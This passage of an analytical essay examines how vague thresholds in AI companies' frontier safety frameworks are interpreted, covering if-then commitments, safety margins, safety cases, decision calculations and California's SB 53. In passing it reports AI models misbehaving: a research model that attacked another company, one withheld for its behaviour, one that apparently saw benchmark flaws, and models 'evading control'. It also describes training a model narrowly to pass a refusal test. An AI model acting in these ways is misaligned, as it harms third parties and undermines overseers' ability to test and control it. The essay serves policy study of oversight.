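However, judging what happens "because of its model" requires a baseline, and Koessler and colleagues list unclear baselines among the unsolved problems. The developer also has to put the result back into words, because detecting a rise of 1 in 10,000 would require a trial involving tens of thousands of people. The published threshold will therefore probably describe a skill, in terms much like those that readers could interpret differently in the first place.

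Readers may also misunderstand the limit's purpose. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them, because the estimates are unreliable. But someone who sees a published limit will expect the developer to hold back any model that exceeds it, as in aviation. The American aviation limit for failures that would prevent a safe landing is one in a billion per flight hour, according to an article with the same main title on the OECD's AI website.

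The current version (3.1) of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses part of this method. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and sets each "Critical Capability Level" at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm in that way. Outsiders can argue about whether those abilities are enough to cause the harm, but they can't tell how likely the harm would have to be before Google DeepMind found it unacceptable.

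Companies have no agreed figure to copy. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. The Frontier Model Forum considers how to decide when a model has crossed a threshold an open question.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Most frameworks contain such commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, works through one in detail. He wrote the paper before he led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

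In his example, the "if" is that a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a "substantial chance" of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

Karnofsky explains much of his threshold's meaning in his notes. A "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 per cent. The malicious person probably has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Karnofsky doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, so readers who agree on everything else could still disagree about whether a weapon that would kill a few hundred people meets the threshold.

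The 10 per cent figure also leaves open what to measure. As worded, the condition depends on a person's chance of success with the model's help. If 11 per cent of people would succeed with the model and 9 per cent without it, the model meets the condition while adding only two percentage points. If 8 per cent would succeed with the model and none without it, the model doesn't meet the condition, even though every success would be due to it. Karnofsky's ideal experiment includes a control group without the model, but he doesn't specify how much better the assisted group must do.

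Nobody can run that experiment, because the participants would have to make and release real weapons. Developers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use harmless substitutes, or have human experts play the part of the model to find out where novices need help. Most often they use question sets that are much easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the threshold, but passing them is only weak evidence that a model has reached it.

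Anthropic got stuck at this point with its biology tests, so it supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available.

Anthropic has since made at least one threshold much less vague. The threshold, in version 3.4 of its policy from July 2026, covers models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and it specifies the whole process, from design to dissemination. In the notes, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, a pool of perhaps hundreds of specialists, and harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. It also suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These details leave readers less room to disagree about what the threshold means, though they can still disagree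 about whether a model meets it.

Karnofsky claims that people who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive can accept the same if-then commitment, since it requires little of the doubters beyond testing. That works when they disagree about timing. If they accept the same words because each side reads the condition differently, the compromise will last only until a model comes close to meeting it.

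### Safety margins and early warnings

If a developer can't tell exactly how capable a model is, it can act before the model reaches the threshold. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic had to test a model each time its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning when the model would still need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The effective compute of a model that narrowly passed as safe could then grow fourfold before the next test, and the model would still be short of the danger level.

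In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic could not confidently predict margins with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The sixfold margin was precise, but Anthropic could not show that its tests provided it. Version 2.2 of the policy allowed release under ordinary safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This was a more honest description of what the tests could support, but it gave outsiders less to check.

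Google DeepMind (2024) planned from the start to run early-warning tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. It now also sets alert thresholds to flag models that may reach a critical level before their next full assessment. These thresholds can be based on expert opinion as well as test scores. After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response, usually involving safeguards.

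If Google DeepMind judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable, because an alert that triggers too early is of little use. But someone who thought that an alert required safeguards would see a company moving the limit just as its model reached it. Anthropic's critic made much the same complaint in 2024 about the "yellow line". Google DeepMind has the better defence because it described this option in advance, although it does not publish the size of its "safety buffer".

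These margins allow for errors in testing. They can also protect a developer when people read a threshold differently, as long as the readings differ only in how strict they are. If some people think a model gives novices meaningful help when it enables 10 per cent of them to succeed, and others think 1 per cent is enough, a developer that acts at 1 per cent satisfies both groups.

A margin is less useful when the readings measure different things. To cover both readings of its threshold for two years of progress in one year, Anthropic would have had to track both AI capabilities and researchers' productivity, and act when either came close to the threshold. Setting a lower cutoff on test scores would not have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because people disagreed about whether High cyber ability was enough to require the safeguard.

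### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. To support the claim that a release won't help novices make weapons, for example, a developer could show that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. If the model has the knowledge, the developer would need to show that the safeguards withstand attempts to get around them and that nobody can steal the weights.

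Google DeepMind uses a safety case to assess the remaining risk from any model that reaches a critical level. Anthropic used to prescribe fixed levels of safeguards, but now recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that a model is safe. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) proposes going further by writing safety cases into the frameworks. Developers would produce them at set points in a model's development and release, choose safeguards based on how much confidence the argument gave, and revise the framework based on what they learned.

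Writing a safety case can expose an ambiguity early, because the developer has to state what it is trying to prove. Under the intermediate reading of OpenAI's cyber clause, OpenAI was required to produce something like a safety case for GPT-5.3-Codex. Critics could then have challenged a particular claim or piece of evidence in it.

It is hard to decide whether an argument is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that one party's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks third parties should ultimately judge these arguments. For now, the developer usually both writes the argument and decides whether it succeeds. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the new version of the framework was an improvement but still relied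 on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, combines several of these methods. Under the final text of July 2025, a company that signs defines tiers for each of the main systemic risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not have reached at least one of them. The company explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

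The code therefore specifies what kind of criteria companies should write but lets them choose the levels. Two companies could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about equally capable models. Pistillo reports that an earlier draft, the second, called for tiers defined on a fixed scale that would be comparable between signatories, "where possible". He wants standards bodies to write a common list of the smaller skills that make up a dangerous ability, for every framework to adopt. That would stop companies from using different words for the same threshold, though people could still interpret the standard's wording differently.

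Pistillo also quotes British government guidance that thresholds should rest on specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information "would agree on whether a given threshold had been met". Of these proposals, this one comes closest to making outsiders' interpretation part of the design. A developer could check for agreement by giving several people the same test results and seeing whether they reach the same answer. But the guidance only sets a goal, and a developer whose observers disagree still has to decide what to do.

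The following calculation estimates how likely each reading is to prevail and how much the developer would lose if held to the reading it did not choose. None of the procedures above estimates either. The numbers are invented for illustration, and no developer is known to use this calculation.

### A choice between two readings

Suppose a company has a model ready for release, and its framework requires a further safeguard on a strict reading but not on a lenient one. The company can rely on the lenient reading and release the model immediately. It can first publish an amendment that makes the lenient reading explicit, give people time to object, and then release the model without the safeguard. Or it can meet the strict reading by building the safeguard before release.

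Let *p* be the chance that the people who matter to the company hold it to the strict reading. The losses below are in arbitrary units and include only the company's own.

| Option | Cost if the lenient reading prevails | Cost if the strict reading prevails | Expected cost | Expected cost at *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 50 | 50*p* | 20 |
| Clarify first | 5 | 20 | 5 + 15*p* | 11 |
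| Meet the strict reading | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The 50 stands for penalties, lost trust and hurried repairs. Clarifying brings a loss of 5 from delay, but it limits the damage if the strict reading prevails, because the company will have stated its position openly before acting. The safeguard brings a loss of 15 under either reading.

Releasing now has a lower expected cost than clarifying when 50*p* is less than 5 + 15*p*, that is, when *p* is below 1/7 (about 14 per cent). Clarifying has a lower expected cost than building the safeguard when 5 + 15*p* is less than 15, that is, when *p* is below 2/3. A company that wants the lowest expected cost should therefore release when *p* is below 1/7, clarify when it is between 1/7 and 2/3, and build the safeguard when it is above 2/3. At *p* = 0.4, it should clarify.

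A company that has no idea what *p* is could use a rule that doesn't need it. One is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Another, called minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much more the company pays than it would have if it had known the outcome and chosen the best option for it. The best option is to release, at a cost of 0, if the lenient reading prevails, and to build the safeguard, at a cost of 15, if the strict reading does.

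| Option | Worst cost | Regret if lenient | Regret if strict | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 50 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Clarify first | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meet the strict reading | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Minimax regret favours clarifying, as expected cost does at *p* = 0.4. Minimising the worst case favours the strict reading, because its worst-case cost, 15, is the lowest. This rule is so cautious that the company would spend 15 on the safeguard even if the strict reading had only a 1 per cent chance of prevailing, which would make the expected cost of releasing 0.5. Minimax regret does not use *p* either, but it includes the money wasted on a safeguard that nobody would have demanded.

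Ambiguous thresholds are easiest to correct when no release depends on them. Anthropic has chosen to clarify ambiguities, but has tended to do so late. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had replaced some of its autonomy tests without also amending its policy, which the policy required on one reading. It said it intended to clarify ambiguities proactively in future. But in 2026 it took five weeks to correct its threshold for two years of progress, and did so only after readers prompted it.

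### Adding the harm from a missing safeguard

The calculation so far counts the blame the company might receive for leaving out the safeguard, but not the safeguard's benefits. Suppose that releasing the model without the safeguard causes expected harm of 10 to other people. The company leaves it out whether it releases now or clarifies first, so this harm adds 10 to the expected loss from each option.

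| Option | Cost if lenient | Cost if strict | Expected cost at *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Clarify first | 15 | 30 | 21 |
| Meet the strict reading | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Building the safeguard is now the option that costs least at *p* = 0.4, and it is also the best choice under the other two rules. Clarifying can no longer cost less than building at any *p*, because clarifying costs at least 15. Releasing now costs least only when *p* is below 0.1.

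The 10 is the same in both columns because the harm does not depend on how anyone reads the framework. If a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, the patients suffer the same harm even if a regulator later agrees that the framework didn't require the safeguard. If the company persuaded everyone to accept the lenient reading, *p* would fall to zero and the company would no longer risk losing 50, but the patients would be in just as much danger.

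A reading can affect the harm indirectly, by changing what the company builds. Suppose clarifying meant waiting for an answer and adding the safeguard if the strict reading prevailed. The harm would then arise only under the lenient reading, and the expected cost of clarifying would be 17 at *p* = 0.4, still more than 15.

The size of the harm depends on the model. If OpenAI was right that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, the harm from leaving out misalignment safeguards was close to zero and the first table applies. But only evidence about the model could establish that, and in this example the evidence would have to be quite good, because at *p* = 0.4 the safeguard is a better choice than clarifying whenever the expected harm is above 4. To estimate that harm, a developer has to weigh a miss against a false alarm, as it does after an inconclusive test.

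### Guesswork and bias

Both *p* and the costs are guesses, but the guess for *p* matters less than the guess for the cost of being held to the strict reading. In the first table, clarifying has the lowest expected cost for any *p* between about 14 and 67 per cent, so people with very different estimates would make the same choice. At *p* = 0.4, however, releasing has a lower expected cost than clarifying if the cost of being held to the strict reading is below 27.5 instead of 50, and developers have too little experience of such disputes to know which figure is more accurate.

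The meaning of *p* is also less clear than it appears in the tables. A regulator may accept the lenient reading while staff and newspapers insist on the strict one, and the company would then face some of the consequences of each. The company could survey readers about what they think a clause requires. That would show how natural each reading is, but a regulator might still adopt the reading most of them rejected.

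The calculation is probably most useful for finding out which estimates the decision depends on. The difference between 11 and 15 is not a measurement. But if a company writes down its figures, others can ask it to defend them, which is harder to do with a general statement that it weighed the risks.

A more serious objection is that a developer that wants to release a model will choose figures that favour release. Koessler and colleagues warn that motivated reasoning can produce artificially low estimates of risk, and a developer could lower several of the estimates in this calculation. Suppose the true figures are those in the last table, with *p* at 0.4, so that releasing costs 30 and the safeguard costs 15. A company under pressure to launch halves three of its estimates, reducing *p* to 0.2, the cost of being held to the strict reading to 25, and the harm to 5. None of these estimates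 looks absurd, but together they put the cost of releasing now at 10, compared with 13 for clarifying and 15 for the safeguard. The company therefore releases the model, although the true expected cost of doing so is twice that of building the safeguard.

A company can reduce this bias by committing to its estimates before it has a launch date, or by getting them from people who have no stake in the launch. It can also check whether it would choose the same threshold with less convenient estimates.

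The order of the decision probably matters more. Even when the calculation includes harm, a low enough *p* can justify leaving out a safeguard that people need. At *p* = 0.05, releasing without the safeguard costs 12.5 and adding it costs 15, so the company saves money by exposing other people to harm for which it is unlikely to be blamed. To avoid this, it could first decide whether the model is safe enough without the safeguard, and consider how people will read the framework only if it is. Legal and reputational costs could then be a reason to add a safeguard but never to leave one out. The company would still need a risk threshold to decide how much expected harm is too much.

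## How ambiguity changes a developer's incentives

A developer often has to decide how much to spend on safeguards without knowing how much outsiders will consider enough. Companies have the same problem with laws that demand "reasonable" care. Economists who studied it in the 1980s found that an unclear standard can make a company too cautious or not cautious enough.

### Why uncertainty pulls both ways

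*Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) tried out the idea on several bell-shaped distributions of possible standards. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) then worked out the general mathematics, which the two published in 1986 as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields. Suppose the railway must pay for all the damage if it takes more risk than the law allows. If it knows the limit, and the limit is best for society, it will comply exactly. If it doesn't know the limit, it might escape liability however careless it is, so it has less reason to prevent damage. But a little more care also raises its chance of paying nothing, and that gain can exceed the damage the extra care prevents.

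Let *x* be the risk the railway takes, *L*(*x*) the expected damage, and *F*(*x*) the chance that the court finds against it. At the level of risk that is best for society, the railway's gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − *F*(*x*)] × *L*′(*x*) − *F*′(*x*) × *L*(*x*)

where ′ means the rate at which a quantity rises with *x*. The first part is the extra damage the railway expects not to pay for. The second is the extra chance of having to pay for all of the damage. If the first part is larger, the railway takes too much risk, and if the second is larger, it takes too little.

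Calfee and Craswell show that a court equally likely to be too strict or too lenient can still change companies' behaviour. In their accident example, such a court often makes companies too careful. Companies are most likely to be too careless when the best level of care cuts the risk almost to zero, because the little expected damage that remains makes the second part of the formula small. Developers aim for very low risks of catastrophe, but even a tiny chance of one can mean a lot of expected damage.

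### A developer that doesn't know the standard

Suppose a developer can buy *x* units of safeguards at a cost of 1 each. Outsiders require some level *z*, which the developer learns only after release. If it has bought less than *z*, it loses 100 in penalties, trust and repairs. It believes *z* follows a normal distribution centred on 50. The standard deviation, *σ*, measures how ambiguous the requirement is. *z* has about a two-thirds chance of being within *σ* of 50.

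The developer's expected cost is *x* + 100 × (the chance that *z* is above *x*). One more unit of safeguards costs 1 and reduces the expected penalty by 100 × *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the height of the normal curve at *x*. The developer should stop buying where these are equal, at *f*(*x*) = 1/100, provided the curve is falling there. Putting in the formula for the normal curve and solving for *x* gives

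*x* = 50 + *σ* × √(2 ln(100 / (*σ*√(2π))))

With *σ* = 5, the fraction is about 7.98 and the square root about 2.04, so the developer buys 50 + 5 × 2.04, or about 60 units.

It then has to compare this solution with buying nothing, because the formula finds only the best point nearby.

| Standard deviation | Solution from the formula | Expected cost of that solution | Expected cost of buying nothing | What the developer buys | Chance that it meets the standard |
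|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no ambiguity) | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| 5 | 60.2 | 62.3 | 100 | 60.2 | 98% |
| 20 | 73.5 | 85.5 | 99.4 | 73.5 | 88% |
| 30 | 72.7 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 72.7, by a hair | 77% |
| 40 | None | None | 89.4 | Nothing | 11% |

(With no ambiguity the formula isn't needed, and the developer simply buys 50. The 11 per cent in the last row is the chance that outsiders turn out to require nothing.)

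Moderate ambiguity makes the developer spend almost 50 per cent more than it would under a clear standard. Just past a standard deviation of 30, spending nothing becomes cheaper, so the developer's spending drops from about 73 to zero. Past about 40, the height of the curve never reaches 1/100, so the formula has no solution. With a standard deviation of 40, spending 50 would cut the chance of a penalty from 89 per cent to 50 per cent, which would lower the expected penalty by only 39.

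Buying an intermediate amount is the worst choice. With a standard deviation of 20, a developer that bought 26.5 units would still have an 88 per cent chance of the penalty, and its expected cost would be 114.5. It would do better to buy either much more or nothing.

*Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov, 2017) uses nearly the same model, but where Calfee and Craswell compare behaviour with what is best for society, it measures the chance that a company's position turns out to be lawful. In Raskolnikov's simulations, clearer standards generally raise that chance. In the table, too, the developer's chance of meeting the standard falls from 100 per cent to 88 per cent as ambiguity grows from 0 to 20, even though the developer spends more. An outsider who sees a developer spending heavily under a vague threshold therefore shouldn't conclude that vagueness makes it more likely to comply.

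Ambiguity also raises the developer's expected cost, from 50 to 85.5 at a standard deviation of 20. If releasing the model were worth 80, the developer would release it under the clear standard but not under the vague one. This fits Baker and Raskolnikov's observation, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, that large companies lobby for clear rules and will even accept less favourable ones to get them.

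### How the penalty is built

The jump to zero depends on the penalty being the same for a near miss and a complete failure. Calfee and Craswell also consider a penalty that starts at zero and rises with the extra harm done. Under that rule, uncertainty can only make a company too careless.

Suppose each missing unit of safeguards does harm of 1, and the developer pays a penalty equal to that harm. Another unit costs 1 but saves 1 only if the developer would otherwise have fallen short, so on average it saves less than it costs. Doubling the penalty corrects this. At 50 units the chance of falling short is one half, so another unit saves an average of 2 × ½ = 1, which equals its cost. The developer therefore buys 50 units however ambiguous the standard is.

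Public criticism looks more like the flat penalty. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, and a small violation would have made much the same headline. Regulators with limited resources, however, may go after the worst violations, partly because these are easier to prove, as Baker and Raskolnikov point out on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017). In that case, a company gains nothing by clearing the standard comfortably, but how far it falls short matters a lot.

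### What the model leaves out

An AI developer doesn't know how large the penalty for a breach will be. California can now fine a company for some breaches, but nobody can predict how much trust the company will lose or how many employees will resign. The size of the penalty greatly affects how much the developer buys. With a standard deviation of 40, it buys nothing if the penalty is 100 and about 97 units if the penalty is 200.

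Detection isn't certain either. The public learned about OpenAI's most worrying research model after it had attacked another company. Suppose outsiders notice four shortfalls in five, so that the expected penalty for a shortfall is 80. With a standard deviation of 20, buying no safeguards costs the developer 79.5, while the best positive level costs 82.7. A one-in-five chance of escaping detection is therefore enough to lower the developer's least costly choice from 73.5 units of safeguards to none.

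A regulator could restore the incentive by raising the penalty to 125, since 125 × 0.8 = 100. Raskolnikov supports this correction for undetected violations but not for unclear law. If the regulator also divided the penalty by the chance that the company's position would fail, a company with a stronger position would face a larger penalty. Its expected penalty would then be the same however hard it tried to comply, which amounts to a ban on the activity.

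The model also assumes that the developer cares only about its own losses. Many people at AI companies care about the harm itself, which gives them a reason to add safeguards that no reader demands. Calfee and Craswell found that dislike of risk also leads to more safeguards when the penalty covers the full harm.

### When the developer writes the standard

Raskolnikov assumes that a company can't change how clear the law is. A developer with a voluntary framework can, because it writes the text.

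The developer has little reason to choose vague words if the penalty stays at 100, since ambiguity raises its costs until it gives up on safeguards. Even then it expects to pay 89.4, compared with 50 under a clear standard. Vagueness becomes attractive if it makes a breach harder to prove. If the penalty is 100 for an obvious breach but 40 for an arguable one, and the standard deviation is 20, the developer would buy no safeguards and expect to lose 39.8, less than the 50 it would spend to meet a clear requirement.

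There is some evidence that a developer faces milder consequences for breaching a threshold when its wording is ambiguous. The reader who accused Anthropic in 2024 of ignoring its threshold for autonomous replication withdrew the accusation after deciding that the text was ambiguous.

A clear but low standard would be even cheaper, because the developer would spend only 20 units if it could publish that requirement and have everyone accept it. But a low number is easy to attack. If the standard uses a word like "sufficient" instead, a cautious reader can imagine 70 while an executive plans for 20. The developer gets credit for the strict reading as long as nobody tests it.

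The power to amend the text matters even more. If the developer can publish a weaker standard before release and lose only 10 to criticism, it will never spend 50 to avoid a penalty of 100, however clear the original standard was. The reaction to Anthropic's version 3 therefore matters beyond that policy, because it helps determine how much Anthropic or another developer would lose by amending its standard next time.

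### Deciding now or deciding later

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow describes the drafter's choice as one between rules and standards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), which restates an analysis he published in 1992, calls a legal command a rule if its content is set before people act and a standard if its content is set afterwards. A list of substances that factories may not release into the water is a rule. A ban on releasing "hazardous substances" is a standard, because a court decides later which substances are hazardous.

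The difference is one of degree and depends on more than the wording. If everyone knows that courts will follow a particular government study, a ban on hazardous substances works almost like a list of banned substances. Similarly, a developer can make "meaningful assistance" more like a rule by announcing in advance which evidence it will rely on.

Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate choice. Detail costs money to write, interpret and apply, but it is more worthwhile when one rule will govern many actions, since the drafter writes it only once. A company may apply a release threshold to only a handful of major models a year, each different from the last, which favours deciding later what the threshold means. But thousands of outsiders have to interpret it, and they would all benefit from a decision made in advance.

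### Doing more than the text requires

The model predicts that developers will over-comply when ambiguity is moderate and the penalty is large. Developers have done more than a lenient reading required. OpenAI counted Astra's refusals on a biology test as correct answers, which put Astra above the indicator threshold. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 although it had determined that Opus 4.6 was below the relevant threshold.

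It is harder to show that unclear wording caused any of this. Both companies attributed their caution to doubts about what the models could do, and they would have had those doubts even if the text had been perfectly clear. Anthropic's report is better evidence of a link, because it covered much the same ground as the document a stricter judgement would have required, but the idea that Anthropic was motivated by fear of a stricter reading is still a guess.

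### Relying quietly on the lenient reading

There is better evidence that developers have relied on lenient readings. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the stricter reading required, and explained its interpretation in a note near the end of the system card. Anthropic also relied on a lenient reading when it replaced some of its autonomy tests without amending its policy.

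Calling this "quiet" is only partly fair, since outsiders know about both cases from the companies' own documents. But outsiders can't tell how common the practice is, because a developer that relied on a lenient reading without mentioning it would leave no public trace.

According to Raskolnikov, lawyers who advise on a new, vague law tend to converge on a shared interpretation even without official guidance. Clients then press them to approve slightly less effort each time, because it costs less. If the government does nothing, companies take weaker and weaker positions. He suggests that a regulator can stop this drift by clarifying the law, or just by repeating that it is still unclear.

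The pressure could be stronger at an AI company, where the people who interpret the framework work for the company that wants the release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could resist it, and the finding that Astra was Critical suggests that OpenAI's process can reach a conclusion against the company's commercial interests. Outsiders can reasonably suspect that interpretations are drifting, but they would need to see a series of internal rulings on the same clause to find out.

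### Drafting vaguely on purpose

People who write authoritative texts sometimes have reasons to be unclear. In *The Value of Vagueness*, Staton and Vanberg argue that judges choose between ambiguous and precise opinions largely for political reasons. A developer could have similar reasons, because it has to satisfy safety researchers, customers and its own product teams.

The frameworks' shared vocabulary might look suspicious. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists its members' biology thresholds and notes that they all qualify the help a model gives with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". Amazon's threshold refers to "material uplift", Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift", and Google DeepMind's to a model that can "significantly assist" someone with few resources.

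But the Forum also offers an innocent explanation for the ambiguity, which is that the definition of "significant" is still an open problem. It admits that developers have to use their own judgement and suggests that the industry agree on a meaning. Some members had already added detail that a company seeking vagueness would have left out. Anthropic, for example, defined its threshold at the time by comparing a model with the online resources available in 2023 and assuming an attacker with funding, no initial expertise and up to a year to work.

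There appears to be no public draft or internal message showing that an AI developer chose a vague word to keep its options open. However, OpenAI acknowledged that its clause on misalignment safeguards was unclear and had apparently still not amended it ten months later, perhaps because it was waiting to finish the wider rewrite of its framework. Outsiders can document such a delay more easily than the motive for it, but a company can benefit from an ambiguity even if it never intended it.

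### Passing the test and missing the point

A precise threshold creates the opposite temptation. Suppose a framework requires a model to refuse 95 per cent of the dangerous requests in a fixed set. The developer can train the model on similar requests until it passes, and spend nothing on monitoring or on defences against new attacks. It then meets the standard exactly, as the theoretical model predicts for a clear requirement, but only on what the test measures.

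Kaplow gives the example of taxpayers who devise complicated schemes to get around simple tax laws. He also warns that when people report on themselves, more precise rules may lead some of them to study how best to report their conduct without changing it. This warning applies directly to AI developers, who run most of their own tests and write their own system cards.

Feldman and Smith also treat the choice as a trade-off between the benefits of better performance and the dangers of evasion. They would usually choose narrower rules where evasion would do more damage, as in much of taxation. They add that the same person can have both good and bad motives, so the relevant difference is not necessarily between good and bad people. A company can also have mixed motives, and its product and safety teams may look at the same test score with different hopes.

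There is little evidence that AI developers comply only with the letter of their commitments. OpenAI's duty to halt development until it has "specified" safeguards would allow this, but the company had introduced real controls by the time it restarted its largest training run, so that episode doesn't show it exploiting the wording. Its treatment of Astra's refusals is evidence against such exploitation, since the raw score would have let it report a result below the threshold.

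### The case for leaving room for judgement

Fixed tests become outdated quickly. OpenAI had to build a new version of ExploitBench because it suspected Astra had seen some of the flaws in the old one. If OpenAI had written the old test into its framework as the definition of Critical, it would have had to choose between following a compromised score and breaking its own rule. The Frontier Model Forum sees a similar problem with fixed baseline years, which may become less useful as the world changes.

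The Forum also thinks that one test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biology threshold, and that developers should weigh several kinds of evidence together. Nobody yet knows which combination is enough, so a developer that fixed one today would be more precise than the science supports.

Developers who use judgement can also act on problems that their metrics don't measure. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, although the framework set no passing score for behaviour. A company that considered itself bound only by its numerical thresholds might have released the model.

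These benefits depend on someone exercising the judgement. A standard lets the decision-maker consider everything, but Kaplow points out that courts have limited time and may consider much less. Tax codes and many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked an open question. A panel of executives with a launch date also has limited time, and "sufficiently minimise" allows them to consider every relevant fact without requiring them to.

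Some of the flexibility people credit to vagueness comes from generality. A general term covers many different cases but can still have sharp boundaries. Lanius discusses the US Supreme Court's phrase "with all deliberate speed", from the school desegregation case *Brown v. Board of Education*, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?* He agrees with the philosopher Roy Sorensen that most arguments for vagueness depend on confusing it with generality, but he rejects Sorensen's conclusion that vagueness has no function in law.

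If OpenAI's disputed clause required misalignment safeguards whenever a High cyber model is used inside the company, it would be general, since it would cover models and uses that nobody has thought of yet. It would also be much less vague than a requirement limited to "large-scale" internal deployment. OpenAI would have to apply safeguards to some small deployments that may not need them, but readers would no longer have to argue about what "large-scale" means.

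## When a developer's own threshold becomes a legal duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, lets the state fine a large AI developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. The law took effect in January 2026 and sets no capability threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, explained that a company can choose the standards and methods in its framework but must then follow them.

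### What SB 53 requires

The duty to publish a framework applies only to a "large frontier developer". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

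Such a company must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies as a result, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models internally.

The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so a developer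 can't defend its model's answers on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same ones.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, including the results. It can do this in a system card. The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see that summary.

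Under SB 53, a company can change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter because it required the company to publish each change before acting on it. SB 53 doesn't settle which version of the framework applies between a change and its publication. A developer might drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model without it on 10 March, and publish the change on 25 March. The company would argue that it had followed the framework in force on the day of release. The state could answer that the law requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, so only the old text counted on 10 March.

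SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers only statements, so a company that reasonably misreads its own framework may escape liability for claiming that it complied and still be liable for failing to comply. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI's good faith could not have settled whether its framework required the missing safeguards.

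A court would have to decide which reading was right, with little guidance from SB 53. Courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. That might encourage a judge to prefer the stricter reading of a framework, but the requirement applies to the text of the act, not to what a company writes. A company could object that fining it for breaking an unclear rule is unfair. That objection is weaker than usual because the company wrote the rule and could have clarified it.

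Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, so a company that leaves out a safeguard for three months while releasing two models might have committed one violation, two, or one for every day.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the Attorney General must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. SB 53 does protect employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation. In a dispute over wording, these employees could be valuable witnesses because they may know how the company understood a clause before anyone challenged it.

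### How New York and the EU differ

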